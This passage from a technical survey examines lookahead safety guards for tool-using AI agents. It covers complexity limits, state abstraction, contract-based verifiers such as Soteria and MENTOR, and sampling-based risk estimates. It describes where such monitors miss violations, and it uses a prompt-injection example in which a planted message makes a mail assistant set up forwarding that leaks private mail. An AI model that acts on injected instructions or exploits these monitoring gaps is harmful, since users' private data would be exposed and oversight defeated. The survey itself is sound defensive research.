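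The comparison covers runs of up to 16 calls, so, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, it may miss conflicts that appear only in longer runs. They chose this bound partly because most of their test cases need only a few steps, and partly because solving time rises significantly with longer runs, especially when there is no conflicting run to find. A guard would therefore take longest to check harmless actions, as with enumeration.

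The formula also tests only the worst continuation, because the solver chooses the agent's later actions as well as the outcomes. It therefore raises the same false alarm about reading mail as the worst-case recursion, unless an engineer adds the guard's own refusals to the formula. Testing the best continuation requires a more complicated formula, in which at each step some action must work for every outcome. Computing the probability of a violation also takes more work, because the solver must add up the probabilities of all the runs that end in a violation instead of finding one such run.

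### How the cost grows in the worst case

Better software would speed up all three procedures, but results from complexity theory limit how much speedup to expect. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in each class are called complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

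| Description of the system | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all states and transitions | Any | Easy: time proportional to the length of the list |
| Facts and deterministic rules | Polynomial in the length of the description | NP-complete |
| Facts and deterministic rules | No limit | PSPACE-complete |
| A list of states that the decision maker observes only in part | No longer than the list | PSPACE-complete |
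| Access rights, with commands that create new users and files | No limit | Undecidable |

The first row concerns whether a violation is possible, which a graph search can answer by visiting each transition once. But nobody has a list of all the transitions for an agent. Engineers describe a system by facts and rules, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that each complete assignment of truth values to the facts is one state. A page of rules can therefore describe more states than any computer could list.

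With such a description and a polynomial horizon, the problem is in NP because a list of actions leading to a violation proves that one is reachable, and a computer can check the list by replaying it. The problem is NP-complete because a lookahead check could solve any logical puzzle. For a puzzle with n true-or-false facts, each of the first n actions sets one fact, and the last action causes a violation if and only if the facts solve the puzzle. A check with H = n + 1 then determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

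The horizon in this argument grows with the number of facts. For a fixed H and a list of possible calls, plain enumeration takes polynomial time, but the exponent is H, so H = 5 can be practical for a fast simulator while H = 10 is not.

Without a limit on the horizon, the shortest route to a violation may be too long to write down. Suppose 20 facts act as the digits of a binary counter, the only action adds one, and the violation occurs when all the digits are 1. Reaching the violation from zero takes 1,048,575 steps. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* credits Bylander (1994) with the proof that deterministic planning is PSPACE-complete for compactly described problems. Planning here means deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal, so the result also applies to a guard that checks whether some sequence reaches an unsafe state.

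Hidden information makes the problem hard even when a system is small enough to list all its states. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) asks, for systems with full and with partial observation, whether some policy earns a given total reward within T steps. Counting a violation as a negative reward turns this into a question about risk. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the question can be answered in polynomial time when the decision maker sees the state and T is no larger than the number of states, but is PSPACE-complete when it sees only part of the state. With partial observation, the best action can depend on everything observed so far, so two paths that reach the same state can't be merged if their observations differ.

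The memory needed remains modest, because a program can explore the tree of possible observations one branch at a time. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses this argument to place a related problem, one that also tracks an observer's beliefs, in PSPACE. A guard for a mail assistant also has only partial observations. It cannot see whether an unopened message contains planted instructions, or what the mail server is doing between calls.

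The last row of the table comes from computer security. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a system as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and access rights in the cells. Commands can test for rights, add or remove them, and create or delete rows and columns. The safety problem is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it. The paper proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands. Because the matrix can grow without limit, suitable commands can imitate any computer program and add the right to a new cell if and only if the program stops.

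The result is relevant to agents because their tools also create accounts, folders and sharing links. It does not apply to a check with a fixed horizon, though, because H commands can add only a limited number of rows and columns. This leaves finitely many cases to search, provided each command has finitely many possible arguments.

All these results describe the worst case over all possible systems. The rules for a particular set of tools may be much easier to check, and the only way to find out is to run the check.

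### Why an agent's state has no natural size

The examples above assumed 10 possible calls per step. An agent that can send an email has far more, because each text it could write makes a different call. If the language model composes text from a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a message of 100 fragments can take 10^500 forms. Treating all of them as a single action called "send an email" makes the count manageable but ignores the difference between a meeting reminder and a list of customers' passwords.

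Text is also hard to check exactly. During manual inspection, Anand and colleagues discarded a few test cases because of engineering problems, such as checks that required one exact string as an argument. A solver can determine whether two strings are identical, but a rule about personal data depends on what the text means.

A separate problem is that a complete description of the agent has to include the transcript, because a language model chooses its next call based on the conversation and tool results so far. The transcript gets longer at every step, and two runs that differ in a single word have different transcripts. If the transcript is part of the state, paths with different histories never merge, and the recursion has to do as much work as enumeration. Models have a maximum input length, which makes the number of possible transcripts finite, but that number is still far too large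 for the limit to help.

The guard can leave out the transcript if it makes no assumption about how the agent chooses. When it checks for the worst or the best continuation, it considers every available call regardless of what the agent has read, so only the environment's state matters. But the environment may contain a shared drive, a website or other people, and these don't come with a list of states either. An engineer must decide which facts to keep in the state, and how exact any check is depends on that choice.

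### What lookahead cost in games

Researchers measured how much computation lookahead takes in reinforcement learning before tool-using agents became common. They tested mostly on games, which have fixed rules that a program can simulate.

Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used enumeration. An Atari 2600 console has only 128 bytes of memory, which is small by the standards of modern software, but those bytes can hold 2^1024 different values, and the rules of each game are hidden inside the console's emulator. The shield therefore runs the emulator before each move instead of building a table of states. It tries every possible sequence of actions for a few steps, with at most 18 actions available at each step, and labels each sequence safe or unsafe. The agent then takes its preferred action among those whose sequences are all safe.

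The shield looked up to five steps ahead. With 18 actions per step, it had to check up to 1.9 million sequences before each move. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for the games and found that agents from all five learning methods they tested violated 24 of them. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violated properties that they considered simple. In Assault, for example, firing too often overheats the gun, and holding fire one frame earlier prevents it.

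For other properties, no horizon that is practical to compute would be long enough. In the game Bowling, a bad throw misses the pins hundreds of frames later. A shield with a horizon of five can detect the problem only when the player can no longer change the result.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) reached much longer horizons by merging paths. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake in which each snake moves through corridors and can change direction only at crossings. While the protected snake travels along a corridor, the shield builds a model of the states that could follow the next crossing and computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each direction. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the risky directions.

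Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations for each setting. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds, and near 30 steps the slowest took minutes. The time grew exponentially with the horizon. An earlier shield by Jansen and colleagues, which analysed every state in advance, needed about 6 hours for a horizon of 10 in a similar game. The two games differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much time the online method saves.

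The lookahead helped the player. With a horizon of 15, the snake never lost through a collision during training. In 100 games after training, the agent trained with the shield won 96, while the agent trained without it won 54.

This result does not justify expecting 17 steps of lookahead for a tool-using agent. Most steps in Snake are forced, because a snake in a corridor can only move forward. Könighofer and colleagues show that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of crossings within reach, and they warn that the method would probably fail if every state required a decision. An agent with tools has to make a decision at nearly every step. However, the agent can usually wait while the shield checks a tool call, which the snake cannot do, and waiting is safe as long as no harm is already under way.

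*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that combines uncertain sensor readings, such as a 0.6 probability of fire on the square ahead, with logical rules about what counts as a crash. A compiler turns the rules into a circuit, a fixed network of arithmetic operations that computes the probability of staying safe. Compilation can take a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and each later evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

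The table shows Yang and colleagues' results as they extended the horizon in a game modelled on Pac-Man. Violations are normalised, and lower is better.

| Horizon | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (seconds) | Evaluation (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | Not reported |

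A longer horizon requires more sensors, because ghosts further away can reach the player within that horizon. The circuit grew about ninefold from one step to two, eightfold from two to three, and 45-fold from three to four. The second step of lookahead reduced violations by about a fifth, but the third by only about an eighth. At four steps, an evaluation took 27 seconds, even though the game has simple rules and a small board.

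### Agent tasks with hundreds of actions

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. None of the studies demonstrated model checking on realistic long tasks. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, but an agent's plan may run to hundreds of actions on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair problems that the review gives as an example.

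Dantas and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of states, which grows too fast for exhaustive checking as plans get longer and involve more kinds of action. Adding agents multiplies the number of states. Two agents with 1,000 states each have up to a million joint states, and three have up to a billion. The guards that do run on live agents avoid this problem because they check one action or a short sequence at a time.

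The finding describes the 38 studies and may not hold for the whole field. The main search ended in May 2026, and one person selected the studies. When three of the reviewers repeated the search in September, they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed, 10 of them published before the original search. One of these, AgentGuard, learns a model of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and checks probabilities against it. The review does not report how long a plan AgentGuard can handle.

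Exact checking scales when a developer has fixed the workflow in advance. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts a graph of the possible steps from an agent's program code and checks rules about their order. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, as expected when the states are listed explicitly. In a test, 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval. But the graph has to exist before the agent starts, and most deployed agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one.

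## Can the state be simplified without losing the danger?

The three-state model of the mail assistant reduces the thousands of messages, contacts and settings in a real mail account to two true-or-false facts. Every check on a working agent needs a reduction of this kind to keep the number of states manageable, but the reduction may drop a fact on which the harm depends.

### Merging states by their facts

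Predicate abstraction, a standard technique in model checking, builds the small model in three steps:

1. An engineer chooses the facts, for example F, "a rule forwards mail to an outside address", and L, "private mail has leaked".
2. Each full state maps to the truth values of these facts. Two accounts that hold different messages but agree on F and L become the same abstract state.
3. The abstract model allows an action to lead from one abstract state to another whenever it can do so for at least one of the full states inside them.

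An abstract state counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe full state.

Suppose the abstract model treats "create a forwarding rule" as one action, whatever the address. Forwarding to a colleague leaves F false, but forwarding to an outsider makes it true. The model includes both outcomes for that action, even though any particular call produces only one.

Step 3 makes the abstract model an over-approximation, and the check therefore sound, as long as the engineer has missed no transition that can occur. When each full state in a real run is replaced by its truth values, the abstract model contains every transition in the resulting sequence. Any real run that reaches the unsafe set in H steps therefore has an abstract counterpart that does the same. If the abstract model contains no such run, no real run can reach the unsafe set in H steps.

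The argument also covers guards that rely on refusing or substituting later actions, provided they use only actions available in every merged state. Otherwise, avoiding danger could depend on a call that the real system rejects.

### Removing false alarms

The converse does not hold, because an abstract run can join transitions that belong to different full states. Suppose the assistant also manages a test account that receives only newsletters. A forwarding rule on this account cannot leak anything private. But F and L do not distinguish the test account from an ordinary one, so the abstract model still contains a path from creating the rule to a leak, and the guard blocks the rule on both accounts.

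Counterexample-guided refinement removes such alarms by adding facts only where they are needed:

1. Search the abstract model for a path to a violation. If there is none, permit the action.
2. Otherwise, replay the path in a more detailed model, starting from the actual current state.
3. If the replay reaches the violation, the alarm is real, so block the action.
4. If the replay gets stuck, look at the abstract state where it stopped. That state merges full states that can take the next step with others that cannot. Add a fact that separates them, rebuild the abstract model and search again.

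On the test account, the replay creates the rule, but there is no private mail to leak. Once the engineer adds whether the account receives private mail to the model, "rule active" splits into two states, one for accounts that receive private mail and one for accounts that receive only newsletters. No path leads from the newsletter state to a leak.

If the full model is finite, refinement ends at the latest when every full state is its own abstract state. A guard that runs out of time can stop refining earlier and block the action, because the only errors that unfinished refinement can cause are false alarms.

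The replay is the difficult step for agents. A chip designer can replay a path on the complete circuit, but a guard for a mail assistant rarely has a detailed model of the mail server. The guard would need an isolated copy of the environment, or a person to review the alarm and identify the missing fact.

### Deleting the forwarding rule from the state

Now suppose the engineer drops F and keeps only L. The states "no rule" and "rule active" merge into a single state, "not leaked". The effect on the guard depends on how the model combines the two states' behaviour.

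If the simplified model keeps every possible transition, "not leaked" can lead to "leaked" under every action, because "rule active", one of the states merged into it, can. A guard that blocks any action after which a leak is possible is then sound but unusable, because it stops the assistant from reading mail or even halting, including in accounts that have never had a rule.

If the model averages frequencies instead, the errors go the other way. Suppose a rule was active in 5% of the agent's logged steps, and the leak rate is 0.2 while a rule is active. The merged state then leaks with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per step, or 1 − 0.99^4, about 0.039, over four steps.

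| Actual situation | True risk over four steps | Every transition kept | Frequencies averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and nobody creates one | 0 | Leak possible | 0.039 |
| Rule active and left in place | 0.59 | Leak possible | 0.039 |

The average risk is within the limit of 0.05, so a guard with a horizon of 5 allows the assistant to create the rule, even though the worst-case risk is 0.59.

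If rules stay as they are for four steps, the average risk of the logged situations is 0.05 × 0.59, or about 0.03. The merged model gives a higher figure, 0.039, because it effectively draws anew at each step whether a rule is active, which spreads the danger over all runs when it is concentrated in a few. More logs would only make the 0.01 estimate more precise, without correcting this error.

An engineer could also record that the leak rate lies between 0 and 0.2 and assume the worst value, as the adaptive shield does. The estimate then becomes 0.59 in both situations, which restores soundness but also brings back the false alarms.

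Two states can be merged without loss if every action leads from both of them to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. The number of unread newsletters can therefore be dropped from the state, but whether a rule is active must be kept because it changes the probability of a leak under every action.

### Enclosing a robot's futures in geometric sets

A robot's position varies continuously, so it has infinitely many full states. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) merges nearby positions into geometric sets. In this system, the language model GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its laser range readings and a goal, and proposes speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. For each step, a safety layer computes a region that contains every position the robot could have reached by then.

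The regions are zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. For example, two vectors in a plane produce a parallelogram. Zonotopes suit repeated calculation because adding two of them only requires adding their centres and joining their lists of vectors.

The safety layer does not need equations for the robot's motion. It uses 600 steps of driving data recorded in an empty environment:

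1. It fits a linear approximation of the motion around the planned action.
2. It moves the current region forward with this approximation.
3. It enlarges the result by three margins, which cover random disturbances, the approximation's errors on the recorded data, and motion between the recorded points.
4. It checks whether the enlarged region overlaps an obstacle.

If a region overlaps an obstacle, the layer adjusts the planned speeds and checks again. If it finds no safe version in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. Every accepted plan must end in a full stop, so the previous plan always leads to a safe stop. The robot executes only the first step of a plan before the cycle restarts.

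The guarantee holds only if disturbances are bounded, the data are dense enough to limit how sharply the motion can change, and the robot can brake and then stay in place. The obstacles must also be stationary, and the robot must detect all of them immediately.

Under these conditions, lookahead takes little computing time. With three obstacles, the check took 0.04 seconds for 3 steps and 0.16 seconds for 10. With five obstacles, it took 0.08 and 0.22 seconds. The time grows slowly because one region per step represents all the paths that lead there. Hafez and colleagues also tried a filter that looks only one step ahead. It had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles and still failed to prevent some collisions, whereas the three-step filter could work with a distance of 0.1 metres.

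The method would be hard to apply to tool calls because it relies on similar actions having similar effects. Turning a wheel slightly faster moves the robot slightly further, but changing one character in an email address can send a file to a stranger instead of a colleague. Data about one call are therefore little help in predicting the effects of similar calls.

### Checking a plan before the first call

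For agents with tools, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the tools instead of the positions. It replaces each tool with a contract, which consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number in the result. A verifier that uses only the contract must allow for every result the postcondition permits, so the contract over-approximates any tool that satisfies it.

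Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are calls with conditions attached. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. Under the plan, the agent looks up the reservation, computes the time since booking, and cancels if it is at most 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check first that the customer has not already flown part of the trip, but the plan omits this check.

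Soteria then moves through the graph with a symbolic state, a formula that describes every combination of values with which the plan could arrive at a stage. It extends the formula as follows:

- At a branch, it adds the condition for taking that branch.
- At a tool call, it adds the tool's postcondition.
- Where several branches meet, it joins their formulas with "or".

Dafny, an automated verifier, uses the formulas to check three properties. Every tool's precondition must hold whenever the plan calls that tool. The plan must not get stuck, so every stage must be reachable and at least one branch must always be open. Finally, the log of calls that Soteria carries along with the formula must satisfy every policy rule at each possible end of the plan. In the example, the log contains a cancellation without an earlier check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects the plan. The language model then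 receives a diagnosis and can try again up to eight times.

The horizon of this check is the length of the plan, and the plan may not contain loops. The agent can still depart from the plan, so during execution a monitor compares each proposed call with the policy rules and the record of the run, much as Agent-C does, and blocks violations. The agent can then use the plan to see which permitted steps remain.

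He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks come from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The other 43 come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, and involve files, documents and a command line. They compared Soteria with an agent without a guard, a guard called NeMo Guardrails that uses a language model as judge, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rate in percent for the best of these four alternatives, then for Soteria.

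| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

On average, the success rate with Soteria was 1.7 times that of the best comparison method. Agents with Soteria broke no policy rule in any setting, while the best comparison method avoided violations in 93% of the tasks.

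Soteria's zero violations come from its monitor, which checks only the next call. He et al. added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts, and none once the monitor was active. With Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 27, 24, 22 and 0.

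Verifying the plan also added little to the success rate, which rose from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 32% with Gemini. No configuration combined a monitor with an unverified plan, so the test doesn't show how that combination would perform. But the results don't suggest that the multi-step check produced most of the improvement.

Part of the gain comes from the agent completing more tasks and has little to do with safety. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human employee. It made a change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. A plan that specifies the next tool call prevents these handoffs.

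Soteria's improvement on Toolathlon depends on counting rule violations. If violations are ignored, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guard, compared with 18.6% under Soteria. Many of the rules concern careful file handling, such as reading a file back after writing it.

The main results also come from a single run per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec had about four per run of the benchmark.

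### Turning a manual into a game

Soteria needs a new plan for each request. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind MANTRA, instead analyses a company's manual once and reuses the result for every task. One example is a manual for booking business trips, which requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is free.

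Language models translate the manual into two kinds of rules. Temporal rules govern the order of calls and what the agent must do before it finishes, such as make the booking. Argument constraints govern the values inside a call, such as the travel class.

A program compiles the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. Each position in the game stands for all histories that leave the same requirements to satisfy. Before the distance check, for instance, the agent still has to check the distance and make a booking, whatever else it has looked up. The game therefore discards only the parts of the history that the rules do not mention.

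Solving the game marks two groups of tools at each position. Unsafe tools violate a rule at once or lead to a position from which the agent can't avoid a later violation. Progressing tools help fulfil an open duty. At the start of the trip example, both booking tools are unsafe and the distance check is progressing. Ending the task remains unsafe until the environment confirms a booking. The solution covers the rest of the interaction, like the closed sets described earlier, so it has no fixed horizon.

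At run time, the guard only has to look up the current position and use a solver to test the arguments of the proposed call. If it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, such as booking the same flight in economy class. With models whose internals are accessible, MENTOR can also change the probabilities of the next tokens so that the agent is less likely to write an unsafe call.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which an agent succeeded in all five of its runs. Across the four MANTRA domains, this share rose from 21–62% to 40–77% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 23–64% to 26–72% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains were largest for weak agents. On the banking tasks of AgentOrca, another benchmark, Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%.

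With the open model Qwen3.6, AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate per run than MENTOR in two of the four MANTRA domains (84% against 79%, and 51% against 49%), though it used rules that MENTOR's translation procedure had written. After 25 tool calls in the MANTRA tests, the guard let the agent end the task even if duties were still open.

### Who writes the facts

Solving the game and verifying the plan are exact calculations, but they start from rules translated from ordinary language. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and contracts, and people then compared the rules with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas. While auditing the results, He and colleagues still found rules that were wrongly encoded or missing, and corrected them. The reported zero violations were measured against the corrected formulas, which were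 also the rules the monitor enforced. If nobody had formalised a policy clause, the monitor would not block actions that broke it, and the evaluation would not count them as violations.

MENTOR relies on a loop of language models instead of human review. One model translates the manual while another writes sample runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares the labels with the verdicts of the translated rules and sends disagreements back for revision. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement on the samples doesn't prove that the rules are correct. The benchmarks' own evaluators scored the tests, so translation errors can appear in the results. In one domain, the open model Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 translated the manual, but on only 34% when Claude Sonnet did.

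Even with correct rules, the guard needs to know which facts currently hold. In MENTOR, another language model, the labeler, reads the user's request and any free-text tool results and turns them into facts such as "the distance is at least 500 kilometres". This is step 2 of predicate abstraction, and if the labeler makes a mistake, the guard works from the wrong position in the game.

Anand and colleagues tested several labelers with two agents, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. In one domain, with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the agents succeeded in all three runs on 80% and 79% of the tasks. With any of five open models as the labeler, neither agent exceeded 9%. Without a guard, the agents succeeded in all five runs on 33% and 23% of the tasks, so a poor labeler was worse than no guard. A small model they trained on GPT-4.1's labels recovered most of the loss, reaching 68% and 60%. In another domain, the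 choice of labeler mattered much less.

The chosen facts can also omit a necessary detail. MENTOR tracks each route separately. If its facts recorded only that the agent had checked some distance, checking Toronto to Chicago would also allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal, which violates the manual. A short distance on one route would cause false alarms by forbidding flights on all the others. The missed violation gets through despite the soundness argument because the remaining facts cannot express the unsafe set.

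Anand and colleagues found a real case of a deleted fact in the scoring program of SOP-Bench, a public benchmark. In its patient intake tasks, an agent must look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. The simulated tool ignores these inputs and returns the correct stored answer, and the scoring program reads only what the tools return. Of the unguarded Qwen3 agent's runs that the program accepted, 68% contained a registration whose inputs did not match the lookups.

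### When a tool breaks its contract

A contract is an over-approximation only while the tool keeps to it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often tools break their contracts. The system keeps a list of trusted facts and checks a tool's precondition against the list before the call, then its postcondition against the result afterwards. If the result fails, the system discards it and leaves the list unchanged.

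On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real tools, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before execution and another 11.8% because of their results. More than half of the rejected results were empty. When Liu and colleagues switched off the check on results, GPT-5.2's average success rate on this benchmark fell from 57.0% to 46.2%.

Discarding a result does not undo what the tool did. Suppose the mail server creates the forwarding rule but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. ToolGate would reject the empty result and keep "no rule" in its list of facts. Every later check would treat reading mail as safe, even though the real account leaks with probability 0.2 per step.

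Soteria is more cautious and aborts the run when a postcondition fails, because its earlier proofs no longer apply. An abort, like any other halt, leaves an active forwarding rule in place.

To stay sound, the guard should instead treat every fact that a failed call could have changed as unknown and allow for both values. In the mail example, it would assume that a rule may be active until a call listing the account's rules shows otherwise, or remove the rule as a precaution.

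This works only if the guard detects the failure. A postcondition covers only the effects its writer thought of, and the verifier treats everything else as unchanged. If a tool for importing contacts also turns on forwarding to the import service's address, it can still return a valid list of contacts. The result then passes the check, and "forwarding rule active" stays false in the guard's state.

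## Can sampled futures replace full enumeration?

A contact importer that quietly turns on mail forwarding defeats any guard that works from a written list of effects. Sampling does without the list. The guard copies the whole environment, lets the agent carry on in the copy, and observes what happens:

1. Copy the environment's current state and the agent's transcript into a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real one.
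2. Execute the proposed action there and let the agent continue until it has taken H steps.
3. Record whether the run entered the unsafe set.
4. Restore the starting state and repeat until there are n runs.
5. Divide the number of violations by n and attach a margin of error.

Each run is a rollout, and the method is called Monte Carlo estimation. In a faithful copy, the importer turns on forwarding just as it would in the real account, so leaks appear in some rollouts even though nobody wrote that effect down. Each rollout also includes the full transcript, so the guard doesn't need a short list of facts or a Markov assumption, but it still has to recognise a leak.

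*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* describes the shortest version of this procedure, which amounts to one rollout with H = 1. A sandbox executes only the proposed action, and a program checks the outcome against the safety rules. If an agent proposes to publish a draft that still contains confidential details, the test run reveals the disclosure. For a longer horizon, the guard also has to run the agent in the sandbox and repeatedly restore the same mid-run state. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that saves and restores an agent's state within milliseconds, built for search and training methods that also branch from the middle of a run.

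### How many rollouts a guard needs

Let p be the true risk and p̂ the share of rollouts that end in a violation. If the rollouts are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

The error is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence if ε = 0.05 and the right-hand side is at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 rollouts are enough.

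A margin of 0.05 is too wide when the acceptable risk is one in a thousand, and shrinking it to 0.001 would take 1.8 million rollouts. If no rollout contains a violation, a tighter bound applies. If the risk were p, the probability of no violations in n rollouts would be (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this falls below 0.05 once n exceeds ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2, so 2,995 rollouts without a violation give 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001.

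| Aim, at 95% confidence | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Estimate any risk to within 0.05 | 738 |
| Estimate any risk to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Show that the risk is below 0.05, with no violation seen | 59 |
| Show that the risk is below 0.001, with no violation seen | 2,995 |
| Show that the risk is below 0.000001, with no violation seen | About 3 million |

Published sample sizes can differ depending on whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. This interval reserves half of the permitted 5% error for the lower end, which raises the required sample size from 2,995 to 3,688.

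Requiring zero violations also causes false alarms. An action with a true risk of 0.01 is well within a limit of 0.05, but 59 rollouts will include at least one violation about 45% of the time. The guard then needs more rollouts to tell an acceptable action from a dangerous one. The confidence level also applies to each check separately. To have 95% confidence that the estimates from 100 checks are all within 0.05 of the true risk, the guard needs 1,659 rollouts per check instead of 738. The increase is modest because the number of rollouts per check grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks.

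None of these formulas contains the number of states. A guard needs 738 rollouts whether 20 facts or 40 million describe the environment. In the earlier example with 10 tool calls and 3 outcomes per call, enumerating every path after one proposed action took 28 days at one second per path. At the same speed, 738 rollouts take 12 minutes, and a developer can run them in parallel. Doubling the horizon H, however, doubles the number of tool calls in each rollout. Computation grows somewhat faster than that when the agent is a language model, because the transcript it has to process gets longer at every step.

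### Choosing an action from four rollouts

A guard that only has to choose between actions needs much less evidence. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, using simulated household robots that find and fetch objects.

The system compares the robot's intended action with up to two alternatives, at most once per episode. It simulates four continuations of each action and picks the action with the highest share of continuations that finish the task without a safety violation. The share of episodes in which the robot finished the task safely rose from 27.91% to 30.23%, a gain of four episodes out of 172, while overall task success stayed at 58.72%. Nguyen and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and do not claim that the simulator restores its state exactly.

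Four rollouts can help identify the better action, but they provide very little evidence about how safe it is. Even if none of the four contains a violation, the 95% upper bound on the probability of one is 0.53.

### One agent, one source of inputs

A rollout follows the agent's own choices, so the average over rollouts estimates the expected risk from the first section, not the worst-case or best-case risk. A developer who replaces the language model therefore has to sample new rollouts. Baheri and Wei similarly argue that a certificate computed from logs holds only for the logged agent if it assumes that agent's behaviour.

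The estimate also depends on what the agent reads during the rollouts. If an attacker's message is already in the inbox, the copy contains it and the rollouts show its effect. Developers usually draw later messages from a collection of ordinary mail. Suppose one message in 1,000 in that collection contains a prompt injection that makes the assistant create the forwarding rule and leave it alone. The estimated risk of reading the next message, over five steps, is then 0.001 × 0.488, or about 0.0005. That is correct for mail drawn at random, but an attacker can deliberately send the message that works, which raises the risk to about 0.49.

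Test reports therefore need to include the share of episodes that contained attacks. In a live experiment by Baheri and Wei, each of 150 episodes had a 0.3 probability of containing a prompt injection, and 39 did. A violation rate measured there would apply to an environment with that rate and kind of attack.

Harmless changes to the input also matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small language models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When they took a single answer to each request, choosing the most probable word fragment at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Rewording a request without hostile intent could shift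 the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The study tested text answers, not tool calls, but an agent that chooses its calls with the same kind of model inherits this sensitivity.

### Searching for the worst continuation

To find the worst continuation, the guard has to try actions that the agent would rarely choose. Random trials are a poor way to do this. Suppose there are 10 possible calls per step and harm follows only one sequence of four later calls. A program that picks calls at random needs 10,000 attempts on average to find that sequence, unless something along the way indicates that it is getting closer.

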